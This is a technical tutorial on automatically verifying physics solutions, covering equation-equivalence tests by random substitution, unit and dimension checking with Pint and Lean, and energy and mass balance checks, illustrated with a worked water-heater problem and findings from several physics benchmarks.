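### Equations and the Andes tutor

Equations are harder to compare than expressions because the same relation can take many forms. For the heater in the water problem, Q = m c ΔT, where Q is the heat it delivers, m the total mass flow, c the specific heat and ΔT the temperature rise. A solver may also write this as ΔT = Q / (m c). The right sides of these equivalent equations are not equal, because one gives the heat and the other gives the temperature rise.

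Equivalent equations can still look different after all their terms are moved to one side. For example, Q = m c ΔT and ΔT = Q / (m c) become Q − m c ΔT = 0 and ΔT − Q / (m c) = 0, and the difference between these left sides does not simplify to zero. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the physics of solids and liquids, uses this rearrangement before assigning partial credit. Its program represents each formula as a tree of operations and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The resulting scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with expert ratings. Similarity can mislead when checking a step, however, because a wrong sign is a small change to the tree but can turn heating into cooling.

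Tutoring software dealt with this difficulty long before language models. Andes, a physics tutor from the University of Pittsburgh and the US Naval Academy, solved each problem in advance, so it had a value for every variable. When a student typed an equation, Andes put these values into both sides, then coloured the equation green if the sides were equal and red if they were not.

In the water problem, a student might write 5.0 × 4.18 × (T − 44) = 150. With the correct outlet temperature, T = 51.177 °C, the left side comes to 150 and the equation turns green. The test would still work if the student rearranged the equation, inserted numbers early or merged several steps into one. This is an advantage over comparing formulas one by one, because a merged equation may not match any single line of the reference solution.

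This check can pass a wrong equation by coincidence. In the water problem, the flows are 2.0 and 3.0 kg/s, so the total flow m is 5.0 kg/s. The equation m = m₂² − m₁² makes no physical sense, but it balances because 3.0² − 2.0² is also 5.0. With flows of 3 and 7 kg/s, it would give 40 instead of 10.

### Solving for one variable at a time

Random values remove most coincidences of this kind. *PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare whole equations. The benchmark's physics problems come from a collection for doctoral qualifying exams. A program searches the model's solution for the formulas in the reference solution, testing each pair of formulas as follows.

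1. Replace constants. Coulomb's law may contain k or 1/(4πε₀), which are the same constant, so the program rewrites both in one form. It also inserts numbers for constants such as the speed of light and for values that the problem provides.
2. Pick one variable at random as the target, and give every other variable a random value between 2 and 20.
3. Solve both equations for the target and compare the full sets of solutions, with a relative tolerance of one in a million.
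4. Repeat with new values and a new target until at least ten trials have produced solutions, but stop after 40 trials. A single disagreement is enough to reject the match.

The program can compare the two forms of the heater equation even when no numbers are given. If it picks m as the target and draws Q = 12, c = 3 and ΔT = 2, both equations give m = 2. If the solver had mistakenly written ΔT = Q c / m, that equation would give m = 18, and the program would reject it.

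Changing which variable the program solves for helps catch errors in terms that are too small to notice. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two equations for x, each with a large term A₀ and a tiny one, A₁t² times a coefficient of about 10⁻⁸. In one equation, the tiny term is twice as large as it should be. The error is obvious if the program solves for A₁ or t, but if it solves for x or A₀, the results differ by less than the tolerance and seem to agree. The error goes undetected in about half of the trials, so the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

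The first stage can undo some of this protection. If the program inserts all the data of a numerical problem, few variables remain for it to vary. With m₁ = 2.0 and m₂ = 3.0 inserted, m = m₂² − m₁² and m = m₁ + m₂ both become m = 5.0, and the false match from Andes returns. Keeping the given quantities as symbols and inserting only true constants is safer.

The matches then feed a scoring graph, which also gives credit for earlier formulas that a matched formula depends on.

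### Where equivalence tests go wrong

Some formulas are equal only for the values a variable can take in practice. Zhao and colleagues mention Kepler's third law, which gives the period of a planet from the semi-major axis a of its orbit. One solver may write the period as 2π√(a³/GM) and another as 2πa√(a/GM). The two agree for every positive a but have opposite signs for negative a, so the program draws only positive numbers.

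However, testing only positive numbers can miss errors. Replacing x with √(x²) loses the sign of x, which matters if x is the displacement of a spring, but the two expressions are equal for every positive x. The range from 2 to 20 is also unsuitable for quantities that must lie between 0 and 1, such as an efficiency. If an equation contains √(1 − η) and the program draws η from this range, the root is not real, so a solver that looks only for real solutions will find none. Only trials that solve for η can succeed. In an equation with many variables, there may be fewer than ten such trials out of 40, and the program then reports that the equations are not equivalent, even if every successful trial agreed.

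A variable may also have to be a whole number. One EngTrace question asks for a signal after a processing step that keeps only every third sample. The reference answer is cos(15πn/8), and one model answered cos(πn/8). The program compared the numbers in the two formulas and marked the answer partly correct, but both experts who read it called it correct. Because n counts samples, it must be a whole number, and the two formulas agree for all whole numbers. At n = 0.5 they give −0.98 and 0.98, so a check that substituted random decimal values would also wrongly reject the answer.

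Functions with several branches cause checks to accept some wrong steps and reject some correct ones. The equation tan θ = y/x holds for two directions 180° apart, while θ = arctan(y/x) gives only one. For a force with components x = −3 and y = −4, the arctangent gives 53°, but the force points towards 233°. A test with positive components accepts the arctangent as a formula for the direction because it is correct in that quadrant. A test that compares every solution for θ may reject the arctangent even where it gives the direction the problem asks for.

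A program can also reject an acceptable step because it loses a root. A ball thrown upward from the ground at speed v is at height zero when 0 = vt − gt²/2. Dividing by t gives t = 2v/g, the time of landing, but loses the other solution, t = 0, the moment of the throw. If the program solves both equations for t, it finds two solutions to the first and one to the second, and rejects the step unless it discards zero. The step is fine if the problem is about the landing. In another problem, the missing root may be the answer, so the check has to account for which solutions the problem requires.

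Approximations fail an equality check because their two sides are not equal. For small swings of a pendulum, solvers replace sin θ with θ. At 0.1 radians this changes the value by only 0.17%, but that is far above a tolerance of one in a million. At 2 radians, the lower end of the range in PRISM-Physics, θ is more than twice sin θ. To test such a step, a program must be told that θ is small. It can then check whether the difference shrinks as fast as it should when θ approaches zero.

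The program can avoid most of these problems by storing a type and a range for each variable along with its value, for example "whole number" or "between 0 and 1", and drawing test values that fit. The symbol table from the previous section is a good place to store them. Types and ranges won't help where two formulas agree only because of something in the problem text, and Zhao and colleagues list such cases among the main failures of their method.

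### What SymPy can and cannot test

Computer algebra systems reach their limits in more advanced physics. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for choosing between many solutions to the same problem in TPBench, a benchmark of theoretical physics problems up to research level. A language model goes through a solution step by step, writes a SymPy script for each calculation and compares the output with the step. The check is not deterministic, because a language model writes the scripts and interprets the results.

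On the harder problems, the verifier divided each solution into an average of about eight steps and used a script for 83% of the steps.

| Operation | Testable with SymPy |
|---|---|
| Algebra with polynomials and fractions of polynomials | Yes |
| Standard derivatives and integrals | Yes |
| Residues, which help to evaluate integrals of complex functions | Yes |
| Approximations and limits | Partly |
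| General tensor calculations, as in general relativity | No |
| Advanced path integrals, as in quantum field theory | No |

In one cosmology problem, the verifier recomputed an integral and found that the solution's result was off by a factor of σ, a measure of a distribution's spread. Such an error is easy to miss in a long derivation. But the verifier also marked down some correct steps because it could not test them. This is a serious fault, since the most advanced solutions are the most likely to contain steps it cannot test.

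The same limits affect final answers. For *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind modern particle physics. They gave every problem a single formula as its reference answer and revised unclear questions so that SymPy could compare the answers. When SymPy finds no match, a language-model judge, Claude Opus 5, compares the solution with the reference answer and reference solution.

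The judge was essential because SymPy alone accepted only 68.0% of GPT-6.1-Sol's 75 answers. The judge accepted the other 24, which raised the score to 100%. Using SymPy alone would also have ranked Qwen-3.5-397B above GPT-6.1-Sol, since Qwen scored 77.3% without the judge and 92.0% with it.

Liu and colleagues explain that physicists can express the same result in different conventions, for example with another choice of gauge, which changes how a field is described without affecting measurements. A computer algebra system treats the two formulas as different because it has no rule for converting one into the other. Sometimes, however, the difference is an error. In one problem, Kimi K3 derived the correct formula for a charge, then multiplied it by the coupling constant e to get a more familiar form. This made the answer wrong because the question had fixed the convention. Whether such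 a factor is harmless depends on the wording of the problem, which is not part of SymPy's input.

This kind of fallback can only raise a score, because the judge reviews only the answers that SymPy did not accept. It can mark a correct answer as correct when SymPy failed to, but it never reviews a wrong answer that SymPy accepted. Any wrong answers that the judge accepts raise the score further. Benchmark developers who use this method should publish both the symbolic score and the combined score, as Liu and colleagues do, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on the judge.

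## Checking units and dimensions

An arithmetic check accepts 2.0 + 80 = 82 even when the 2.0 is a mass flow and the 80 is a temperature. A dimension check rejects that sum because the two numbers represent different kinds of quantity. A dimension check can also test a single formula, whereas an equivalence check needs a second formula to compare it with.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

The International System of Quantities has seven base dimensions: length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. Every other dimension is a product of powers of these. Speed is length divided by time, so its exponents are 1 for length, −1 for time and 0 for the rest. A program can store the exponents as a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) defines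 a dimension slightly more generally, as a function that assigns an exponent to each base dimension. This lets users add base dimensions of their own, such as currency.

The program works through a formula from the innermost terms outwards, using these rules.

| Expression | Condition | Exponents of the result |
|---|---|---|
| a × b | None | Add those of a and b |
| a / b | None | Subtract those of b from those of a |
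| aⁿ | n is a pure number | Multiply those of a by n |
| a + b, a − b | a and b have the same dimension | Same as a |
| a = b | a and b have the same dimension | None, since this is a statement |
| exp(a), log(a), sin(a) | a has no dimension | All zero |

Some correct lines fail if a program applies these rules too literally. In "the forces add up to 0", the 0 has no unit, so the program must let a bare zero take any dimension. Solvers also write ln T₂ − ln T₁, which takes logarithms of temperatures. The program should merge this into ln(T₂/T₁) before testing it.

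Step 3 of the water problem uses the formula ΔT = Q̇ / (ṁ c_p). Only four base dimensions matter here.

| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q̇, heat per unit of time | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| ṁ, mass flow | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c_p, specific heat | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| ṁ c_p | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Q̇ / (ṁ c_p) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ΔT, temperature rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

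The last two rows agree, so the formula passes. If the solver had written ΔT = Q̇ ṁ / c_p, the right side would have exponents of 2 for mass, −2 for time and 1 for temperature, and the check would fail. The extra factor has the dimensions of mass flow squared, which suggests that ṁ belongs in the denominator.

### Watts divided by kilojoules

The second planted error in the water problem is a missing conversion. The solver changes the heater's 150 kW to 150,000 W but leaves the specific heat in kilojoules:

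150,000 / (5.0 × 4.18) = 7,177 K.

The arithmetic is correct, and the dimensions agree because watts and kilowatts have the same exponents. Only a unit check finds the error, because it also tracks the factor of 1,000 between them.

Pint, a Python library for quantities with units, can do both checks:

```
from pint import UnitRegistry

ureg = UnitRegistry()
Q_ = ureg.Quantity

heat = Q_(150_000, "W")
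flow = Q_(5.0, "kg/s")
cp = Q_(4.18, "kJ/(kg*K)")
rise = heat / (flow * cp)

rise.check("[temperature]")  # True
rise.magnitude               # about 7177.03
rise.to("K").magnitude       # about 7.177
```

The `check` method tests only the dimension. Pint does not simplify units by default, so it first gives the result as 7,177 watt-seconds times kelvin per kilojoule. Converting this to kelvin divides the number by 1,000 and gives 7.177 K, which shows that the solver's 7,177 K is wrong.

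The program must convert both quantities to the same unit before it compares their values. Zi and colleagues built their step checker on Pint, and the rule in their paper requires the numbers to agree to within one part in 100,000 and sets a separate condition for the units. A careless implementation of that rule would compare 7,177.03 with 7,177, confirm that both units measure temperature, and pass the step even if the units were different.

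Pint's error messages fit the three verdicts from earlier. Converting a speed to joules raises a `DimensionalityError`, so the step has failed. An unknown unit raises an `UndefinedUnitError`, which doesn't show whether the physics is right, so the step is "not checked".

### Temperatures and angles

Zero on the Celsius scale is 273.15 K, so converting a Celsius temperature to kelvins requires adding 273.15, but converting a temperature difference does not. Pint's *Temperature conversion* describes separate Celsius units for the two cases, `degC` for temperatures and `delta_degC` for differences. Subtracting one temperature from another gives a difference, and adding a difference to a temperature gives a temperature. Pint raises an error for most other combinations.

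These precautions block two correct steps in the water problem. Step 4 adds 7.18 K to 44 °C, and Pint rejects the addition because the kelvin value could be either a temperature or a temperature difference. The program must first convert the rise to `delta_degC`. Converting it to `degC` by mistake would turn 7.18 K into −265.97 °C.

Step 2 multiplies 80 °C by a mass flow, which also raises an error in Pint by default. An optional setting converts such temperatures to kelvin before multiplying. The mixing step then gives 317.15 K, which is again 44 °C. Both scales give the same temperature here because the step takes a weighted average, which leaves the offset between them unchanged.

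The temperature scale matters in a ratio. If a gas in a sealed, rigid container warms from 20 °C to 80 °C, its pressure rises by a factor of 353.15 / 293.15 = 1.20. A solver who divides the Celsius values gets 4 instead. Both ratios are pure numbers, so a dimension check accepts either. An error from Pint about Celsius values may mean a real mistake or a harmless shortcut, so the program should recompute the step in kelvin before judging it.

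Angles count as dimensionless, because an angle in radians is one length divided by another. *What are “compatible units”?*, a page in the documentation of the Pint add-on Pinttrs, shows that adding 1 and 1 degree in Pint gives 1.01745, because Pint converts the degree to radians and adds it as a pure number. Pinttrs therefore has a stricter test of whether two units are compatible. Degrees are still worth recording as a unit, since the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5 but the sine of 30 radians is −0.99. Frequency and angular frequency are harder to separate because both have the dimension 1/time, so a dimension check does not catch a missing factor of 2π between them.

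Torque and energy also have the same dimension, force times length, so a program that compares only units will accept a newton-metre of torque in place of a joule of energy, or the reverse. To tell them apart, the symbol table needs another column for the kind of quantity, and the program needs rules such as "torque times angle gives energy". Few worked solutions confuse the two, so the extra work is probably worthwhile only for subjects such as machine design.

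### Formulas with hidden units

Engineers use many empirical formulas that work only in particular units. Manning's formula gives the speed of water in an open channel as

v = R^(2/3) S^(1/2) / n,

where R is the hydraulic radius (the area of the flow divided by the length of channel wall it touches), S is the slope and n is a roughness value from a table. If n is a pure number, as tables usually list it, the right side has the dimension of length to the power 2/3, which is not a speed. A dimension check rejects this correct formula.

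The program can treat such a formula as a function that takes bare numbers. Pint's *Wrapping and checking functions* shows how to wrap the function by declaring the units of its inputs and output. Its example is a function for the period of a pendulum that expects a length in metres. The wrapped version accepts 100 centimetres, converts them to 1 metre, and returns 2.006 seconds. A similar wrapper for Manning's formula would find the error if a solver entered a radius of 20 mm as 20 instead of 0.020, which makes the speed 100 times too high. Someone has to write a wrapper for each formula and choose the right version of the formula, since the version for feet has an extra factor of about 1.49.

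Pint also has a decorator (a short instruction placed above a function) that checks the dimensions of the function's inputs. It does not check the returned value, so a function with a wrong formula can still pass if its inputs have the right dimensions.

Solutions in theoretical physics may omit units by convention. Particle physicists often use natural units, in which the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ both equal 1. Energy, momentum and mass are then related by E² = p² + m², which fails an ordinary dimension check. In these units, mass, momentum and energy share one dimension, and length and time have its inverse, so a program can replace the seven exponents with a single power of energy. The simplified check still rejects E = m², but it can't detect a missing c or ħ.

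Pint also offers contexts, which its *Developer reference* describes as sets of functions that convert one dimension into another. A checker should switch on such conversions only if the problem states a convention that allows them. Otherwise it would accept E = m even in a problem that uses kilograms and joules.

### Units that appear only in the last line

Many solutions show no units until the final result. The checker can fill in the missing ones from the symbol table and then calculate the unit of the result. It must not choose a unit for a bare number just to make the line balance, since the check could then never fail. If the checker can't trace a number to its source, it marks the step "not checked".

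Models can also lose track of units. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers changed the units of intermediate values and had models finish the solutions. In one case, the partial solution gave 10,800 seconds where the original had 180 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the change, recomputed the value and reached the right answer. In another example, GPT-4o mini built on the changed value and reported a wrong final answer of 9,600 seconds. Models often rechecked their work after arithmetic errors, but they frequently carried unit errors through without comment. The figures for units are uncertain because many questions did not specify a unit for the answer.

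### Units in Lean

Researchers have studied dimension checks in programming languages since the 1970s. Proof assistants can make the check part of a formal statement. In Lean, every expression has a type, which determines where it can appear. If a physical quantity's type includes its dimension, Lean rejects an equation between a speed and a length before anyone tries to prove it.

In *physical units*, an online discussion among Lean users, Walck (2025) asked about a system for checking units in Lean, and the mathematician Terence Tao replied with one. One of Tao's examples is to prove that a force is 6 newtons, given that force equals mass times acceleration, the mass is 2 kilograms and the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared. Lean treats momentum and mass times speed as the same type without a separate proof. The first version allowed only whole-number exponents, which excluded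 units such as volts per square root of a hertz, used for electrical noise. Tao soon extended it to fractional exponents.

Joseph Tooby-Smith, who develops a Lean library for physics, argued in the same discussion that a proof assistant should do more than track dimensions. An equation is dimensionally correct if its truth does not depend on the choice of units. Tooby-Smith wants each such equation to come with a theorem that it holds in any units, so that a user can switch from, say, SI units to Planck units without a new proof.

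Li and colleagues built PhysLib, the library behind their Lean4Physics project, on Tao's system. It adds rates of change, such as velocity as the derivative of length with respect to time, and physical laws sorted by topic, with mechanics the most complete. (The name is ambiguous. *LeanFlow* (2026) uses a community library also called PhysLib, which appears to be a separate project.)

LeanPhysBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains 200 theorems, 104 at college level and 96 from competitions. In one college problem, the position of an object is 3t² − 2t, with units attached to both coefficients, and the model must prove that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the initial velocity is −2 m/s. Models got 16 attempts at each theorem, with and without the text of PhysLib in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 proved 30 of the college-level theorems with PhysLib and one without it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2,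 a model trained for mathematical proofs, proved ten with PhysLib and seven without it. The comparison mostly shows how much these 2025 models depended on seeing unfamiliar definitions.

If a statement written with these types compiles, its equations are dimensionally consistent. If the proof compiles too, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, including any conversion factors. But PhysLib lets an author bypass the dimension check by taking the bare number out of a quantity. One competition problem does this to compare a friction force with its limit, and Lean would accept the same comparison between a force and a length.

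The definition Bobbin and colleagues use has another gap. Under their rule for addition, the sum of two equal dimensions is that same dimension, but other sums are not forbidden, so Lean assigns an unspecified dimension to a length plus a time instead of reporting an error. The mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove something about the result.

Checking types doesn't catch a wrong law in the assumptions either. If the distance in the college problem had been written as at² instead of at²/2, the types would still match.

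### Errors with the right units

A unit check cannot detect a wrong or missing dimensionless factor, such as the ½ missing from at². In the water problem, a solver who calculates the cross-section of the pipe as πd² instead of πd²/4 still gets an area in square metres and a speed in metres per second, but the speed is 0.252 m/s, a quarter of the correct value.

A dimensional check also misses sign errors. Zhao and colleagues show a solution in which the model differentiated two energy terms and reversed the sign of both forces, which turned attraction into repulsion. Every term still had the dimension of a force.

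The same is true if a solver picks the wrong variable of the right kind. In another of their examples, the task is to find the width of a satellite's beam when it reaches the ground. The model multiplied the beam's angle by the satellite's distance from the centre of the Earth and got 51,450 m. It should have used the satellite's height above the ground, which gives about 43,700 m. Both distances are in metres. Swaps like this pass unit checks so reliably that Zi and colleagues make them on purpose to train their process reward model.

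Düzkar found an error with a dimensionless factor in many solutions to compressor problems. The isentropic efficiency η of a compressor compares the work an ideal machine would need with the work the real one needs. The real machine needs more, so the ideal work must be divided by the efficiency:

w = (h₂ₛ − h₁) / η.

Here h₁ is the enthalpy (a measure of energy content) of the gas at the inlet, and h₂ₛ is what it would be at the outlet of an ideal compressor. A real turbine delivers less work than an ideal one, so the solver multiplies the ideal work by the efficiency. Models frequently multiply for compressors too, when they should divide. If the ideal work is 40 kJ/kg and the efficiency is 82%, dividing gives the correct result of 48.8 kJ/kg, while multiplying gives 32.8 kJ/kg. Both results have the right units because efficiency is a pure number.

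Düzkar reports that the six models scored between 55% and 75% on compressors, the lowest range of any component. The reversed formula is only one cause. Most questions about the refrigerant R-134a involve compressors, and models often get its properties wrong. Pumps also consume work, so their efficiency belongs in the denominator too, yet every model scored at least 97.5% on them. This suggests the refrigerant data accounts for much of the difference.

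### How common unit errors are

Unit errors are rare in published error counts. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors of 17 models on CMPhysBench into eight categories. Of the 6,476 errors, 49 (about 0.8%) concerned units or dimensions, while 58% were misused concepts or models of the physics and 26% were mathematical or logical errors. No model had more than six unit errors. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the benchmark's answers are formulas, which require little unit conversion.

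Zhao and colleagues had a language model classify the first error in solutions by six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most common types were wrong conditions or assumptions, mistakes in derivation or computation, and a wrong model of the physical process. Unit errors had their own category but were not among the most common. The benchmark's problems specify the units of their variables, which probably makes unit errors less likely than in ordinary questions.

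One unit error they show is much like the planted one. A solution about radioactive dating used a decay rate per year with a counting time in hours. The classifying model described the formulas as dimensionally inconsistent, but years and hours have the same dimension, so only a unit check would find the missing factor of about 8,766.

Studies of newer models do not count unit errors separately. Liu and colleagues divided errors in quantum field theory into conceptual errors, calculation errors, familiar textbook results used in the wrong place, and failures to follow the instructions. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics, groups unit conversion errors with arithmetic and substitution mistakes. Neither study shows whether current models still make unit errors at the rate Wang and colleagues found.

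If that rate held, a perfect detector of unit errors would catch about one error in 130. A dimension check can do somewhat better, because it also catches some errors from other categories. For example, the formula Q̇ ṁ / c_p would probably count as a derivation error, but a dimension check would still catch it.

Unit errors can be far more common when a task consists mainly of conversions. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a quantity is expressed in a different form. A Mistral model got 301 of 1,000 questions with changed units wrong, after the team corrected for formatting. In 265 of the 301, the answer was off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The questions came from only four templates, so the rate does not generalize to other problems. Still, given this pattern, any check against a reference value could easily test whether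 the ratio of a wrong answer to the reference is a power of ten and, if so, report a likely unit error.

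## Checking conservation relations and physical limits

A conservation relation is an equation in which what enters a system equals what leaves plus what accumulates. It links numbers from different steps of a solution, so it can expose a wrong formula even when the units and arithmetic are correct. Mass, energy, momentum, electric charge and the atoms in a chemical reaction can all be checked this way.

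### An energy balance over the heater

Step 3 of the water problem gives a temperature rise of 7.18 K. A program can test it as follows.

1. Choose the system boundary. Here it encloses only the heater, so water crosses it at both ends and heat enters from outside.
2. Write the balance. The flow is steady and nothing accumulates, so the water must take up all the heat: ṁ c ΔT = Q̇.
3. Insert the solution's own numbers. The left side is 5.0 × 4.18 × 7.18 = 150.06 kW, and the right side is 150 kW.
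4. Compute the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. It is 0.06 kW.
5. Compare the residual with what rounding can explain. The solver rounded only the temperature rise, and 7.18 can stand for any value within 0.005 K of it. That allows 5.0 × 4.18 × 0.005 = 0.10 kW, so the step passes.

```
flow, cp, heat = 5.0, 4.18, 150    # exact values
rise, half_unit = 7.18, 0.005      # rounded by the solver

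residual = flow * cp * rise - heat     # 0.062 kW
allowed = flow * cp * half_unit        # 0.1045 kW
abs(residual) <= allowed               # True
```

If a balance contains several rounded values, the program calculates how much the residual changes when each one shifts by half a unit in its last digit, and adds up these changes. The sum is the worst case, in which every rounding error shifts the residual in the same direction.

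### A plain average in the mixer

The third planted error is conceptual. Step 2 uses the plain average mentioned earlier, (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 °C. The result passes the arithmetic and unit checks, and the mass balance still holds because 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0.

The energy balance uses a boundary around the mixer. No heat crosses it, so the hot stream must give up exactly as much as the cold stream takes in.

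| Temperature after mixing | Hot stream gives up | Cold stream takes in | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 °C | 2.0 × 4.18 × 36 = 300.96 kW | 3.0 × 4.18 × 24 = 300.96 kW | 0 |
| 50 °C | 2.0 × 4.18 × 30 = 250.8 kW | 3.0 × 4.18 × 30 = 376.2 kW | 125.4 kW |

At 50 °C, 125.4 kW has no source. Rounding to the nearest degree would explain only about 10 kW of it.

### Fixed percentages

Many checkers accept any residual below a fixed percentage instead of working out the effect of rounding. The result then depends on what the program divides the residual by. The mixer's residual is 33% of the 376.2 kW that the cold stream takes in. If the program instead measures the energy of each stream from absolute zero, the streams carry 6,628 kW into the mixer, the same residual is only 1.9%, and a 2% tolerance accepts the wrong temperature. Dividing by the heat exchanged is safer because that quantity doesn't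 depend on where the temperature scale starts.

In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a small test program for each of 1,080 physics problems. Their instructions call for a relative tolerance of 1% or an absolute one of 0.01, whichever is more lenient. On the heater balance, 1% is 1.5 kW, about 14 times what rounding allows. The absolute tolerance is a greater risk because it ignores the unit. The pipe in the water problem has a cross-section of 0.005027 m², so even half that area would be within 0.01 of the correct value. Their sample program avoids this by dividing each residual by a typical energy or length from the problem before comparing it with 0.01.

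A numerical simulation has errors from dividing space and time into small steps as well as from rounding, so rounding error alone can't set the tolerance for checking it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) has models write programs that solve differential equations. Such a program can run and return finite values of the right shape but still violate the equation. The method gives no credit to programs that fail to run, and it ranks the rest by the quality of their solutions instead of setting a pass mark.

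### Circular and independent checks

The heater balance is a weak test of step 3 because the solver used it to find the temperature rise. Multiplying 7.18 by 20.9 only reverses the solver's division. The balance would catch the earlier slip, since a rise of 7.71 K gives a residual of 11.1 kW, but the arithmetic check already does. It would not reveal that some of the 150 kW escapes to the room. The mass balance in step 6 is circular in the same way, so a speed based on the wrong pipe diameter satisfies it.

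Checking a balance is more informative when the solver didn't use that balance to get the number, as with the plain average. Solutions that use property tables offer more opportunities for such checks. For example, the work a turbine delivers per kilogram of steam should equal the drop in enthalpy between inlet and outlet if no heat escapes and changes in speed and height are negligible. Düzkar found that models occasionally reported a turbine work that did not match their own stated enthalpies. A program can find this contradiction without a reference solution, although it can't determine which of the three numbers is wrong.

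A larger boundary can also help. Around the mixer and heater together, the energy that enters, measured from 0 °C, is

2.0 × 4.18 × 80 + 3.0 × 4.18 × 20 + 150 = 1,069.6 kW.

At the correct outlet temperature of 51.18 °C, 1,069.66 kW leaves. At the 57.18 °C given by the plain average, 1,195.06 kW leaves, about 125 kW too much. This check needs only the outlet temperature and the data in the problem, so it works even if the solver never shows the temperature after mixing.

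The larger balance is the sum of the two smaller ones, so running all three gives only two independent tests. The larger balance can miss errors that cancel. If a solver wrote a temperature of 50 °C after mixing and a rise of 1.18 K, the outlet temperature would be correct and the larger balance would close, but both smaller ones would fail.

Several formulas can amount to a single test. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes tests for circuit data generated by language models. One test calculates the resistance R from voltage and current, and another requires three formulas for electrical power to agree: voltage times current, current squared times R, and voltage squared divided by R. The formulas always agree if R comes from the same voltage and current, even if those values are wrong. For example, if the voltage is 12 V and the true current is 2 A, but the model writes 3 A, the calculated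 resistance is 4 Ω and all three formulas give 36 W instead of the true 24 W.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a ball that moves up a smooth quarter-circle track of radius R in an electric field. Gravity does work of −mgR on the ball and the field does 2mgR, so its kinetic energy must increase by mgR. One solution left the speed unchanged and then calculated a path consistent with this wrong speed. The checker still found the error in the energy balance because it took the work from the problem, not from the solution.

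### Inequalities and limiting cases

Some physical laws only set a limit. In an adiabatic process, one without heat exchange, the entropy of the fluid can't decrease. Checking this limit catches the reversed efficiency formula that Düzkar found in many solutions to compressor problems.

Take air with a specific heat of 1.005 kJ/(kg K), which enters an adiabatic compressor at 300 K and leaves at ten times the pressure. An ideal compressor would heat it to 579 K and need 280.6 kJ/kg of work. The real one has an efficiency of 85%. The change in entropy is

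Δs = 1.005 ln(T₂/300) − 0.287 ln(10),

in kJ/(kg K), where T₂ is the outlet temperature.

| Step | Work | Outlet temperature | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 0.85 (correct) | 330.1 kJ/kg | 628 K | +0.082 kJ/(kg K) |
| Multiply by 0.85 (wrong) | 238.5 kJ/kg | 537 K | −0.075 kJ/(kg K) |

The negative value rules out the second solution. The program could also compare the work values, since a real adiabatic compressor can't need less work than the ideal one. Both tests assume the compressor is adiabatic. If the machine cools the air during compression, the air's entropy may fall and the work may drop below 280.6 kJ/kg.

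A limit is usually a weaker check than a balance because a range of wrong values can satisfy it. In the mixer, the temperature must lie between 20 and 80 °C, and the total entropy must not decrease, which rules out anything below 42.7 °C. The plain average, 50 °C, is wrong but passes both tests.

No heat engine can exceed the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures in kelvin. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and those of all possible outcomes must sum to 1. Rounding can also affect this sum. Three equal probabilities written as 0.33 add up to 0.99, which differs from 1 by less than the 0.015 that rounding allows.

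The square of a speed can't be negative. In another solution to the ball problem, the model misread the heights of two points and got v² = −gR. It then set the electric field to zero without looking for the mistake, which made the contradiction disappear. Testing only the final speed would miss this, so a program should test every intermediate quantity, including those the solver later abandons.

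A limiting-case check sets a variable to an extreme value where the answer is known and compares the formula's result with that answer. If no hot water enters the mixer, the outlet must be at 20 °C. The correct formula, (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂), gives 20 °C when the mass of hot water, m₁, is zero, but (T₁ + T₂) / 2 still gives 50 °C.

Yang and colleagues' program reruns a solution with a slightly different input and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the ball problem, the speed at the top of the track is proportional to the square root of the radius, so a 10% larger radius should raise the speed by 4.9%. In the mixer, increasing the hot flow from 2.0 to 2.2 kg/s should raise the temperature from 44 to 45.4 °C, while a plain average of the inlet temperatures would not change. The test works only if the solution is a formula or code, and it misses a wrong constant factor if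 it looks only at relative changes.

### Accounting identities

Accountants use the same method. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can verify financial statements, starts from identities such as the rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity and the rule that the cash flow statement must match the changes in the balance sheet. For a bank account, the new balance equals the old balance plus credits, minus debits, with any adjustments included. If an account starts at 1,200, receives 300 and pays out 450, it should end at 1,050, so a statement that shows 1,005 has a residual of 45.

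The residual does not show where the mistake is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that a program may have misread the document, or the document itself may be inconsistent. Similarly, when a program extracts numbers from a worked solution, the mistake may be in the extraction or in the solution.

Overlapping identities can narrow down where an error is. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) lists 26 identities for quarterly company accounts. One is that cash, inventory, receivables and other current assets add up to total current assets, and another is that total current and non-current assets add up to total assets. If the first fails and the second holds, the error is probably in one of the individual current asset items. Balances over the mixer, the heater and both together narrow down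 an error in the same way.

### How a balance check goes wrong

The boundary may not match the terms in the equation. If someone draws it around the mixer and heater but leaves the heater's 150 kW out of the equation, a correct solution has a residual of 150 kW. A program can look for missing terms before it inserts any numbers. *Automating Physics-Based Reasoning for SysML Model Validation* (2025) checks diagrams of engineered systems for outputs of mass or energy without a matching input, inputs without a matching output, and materials that change state although no energy enters or leaves.

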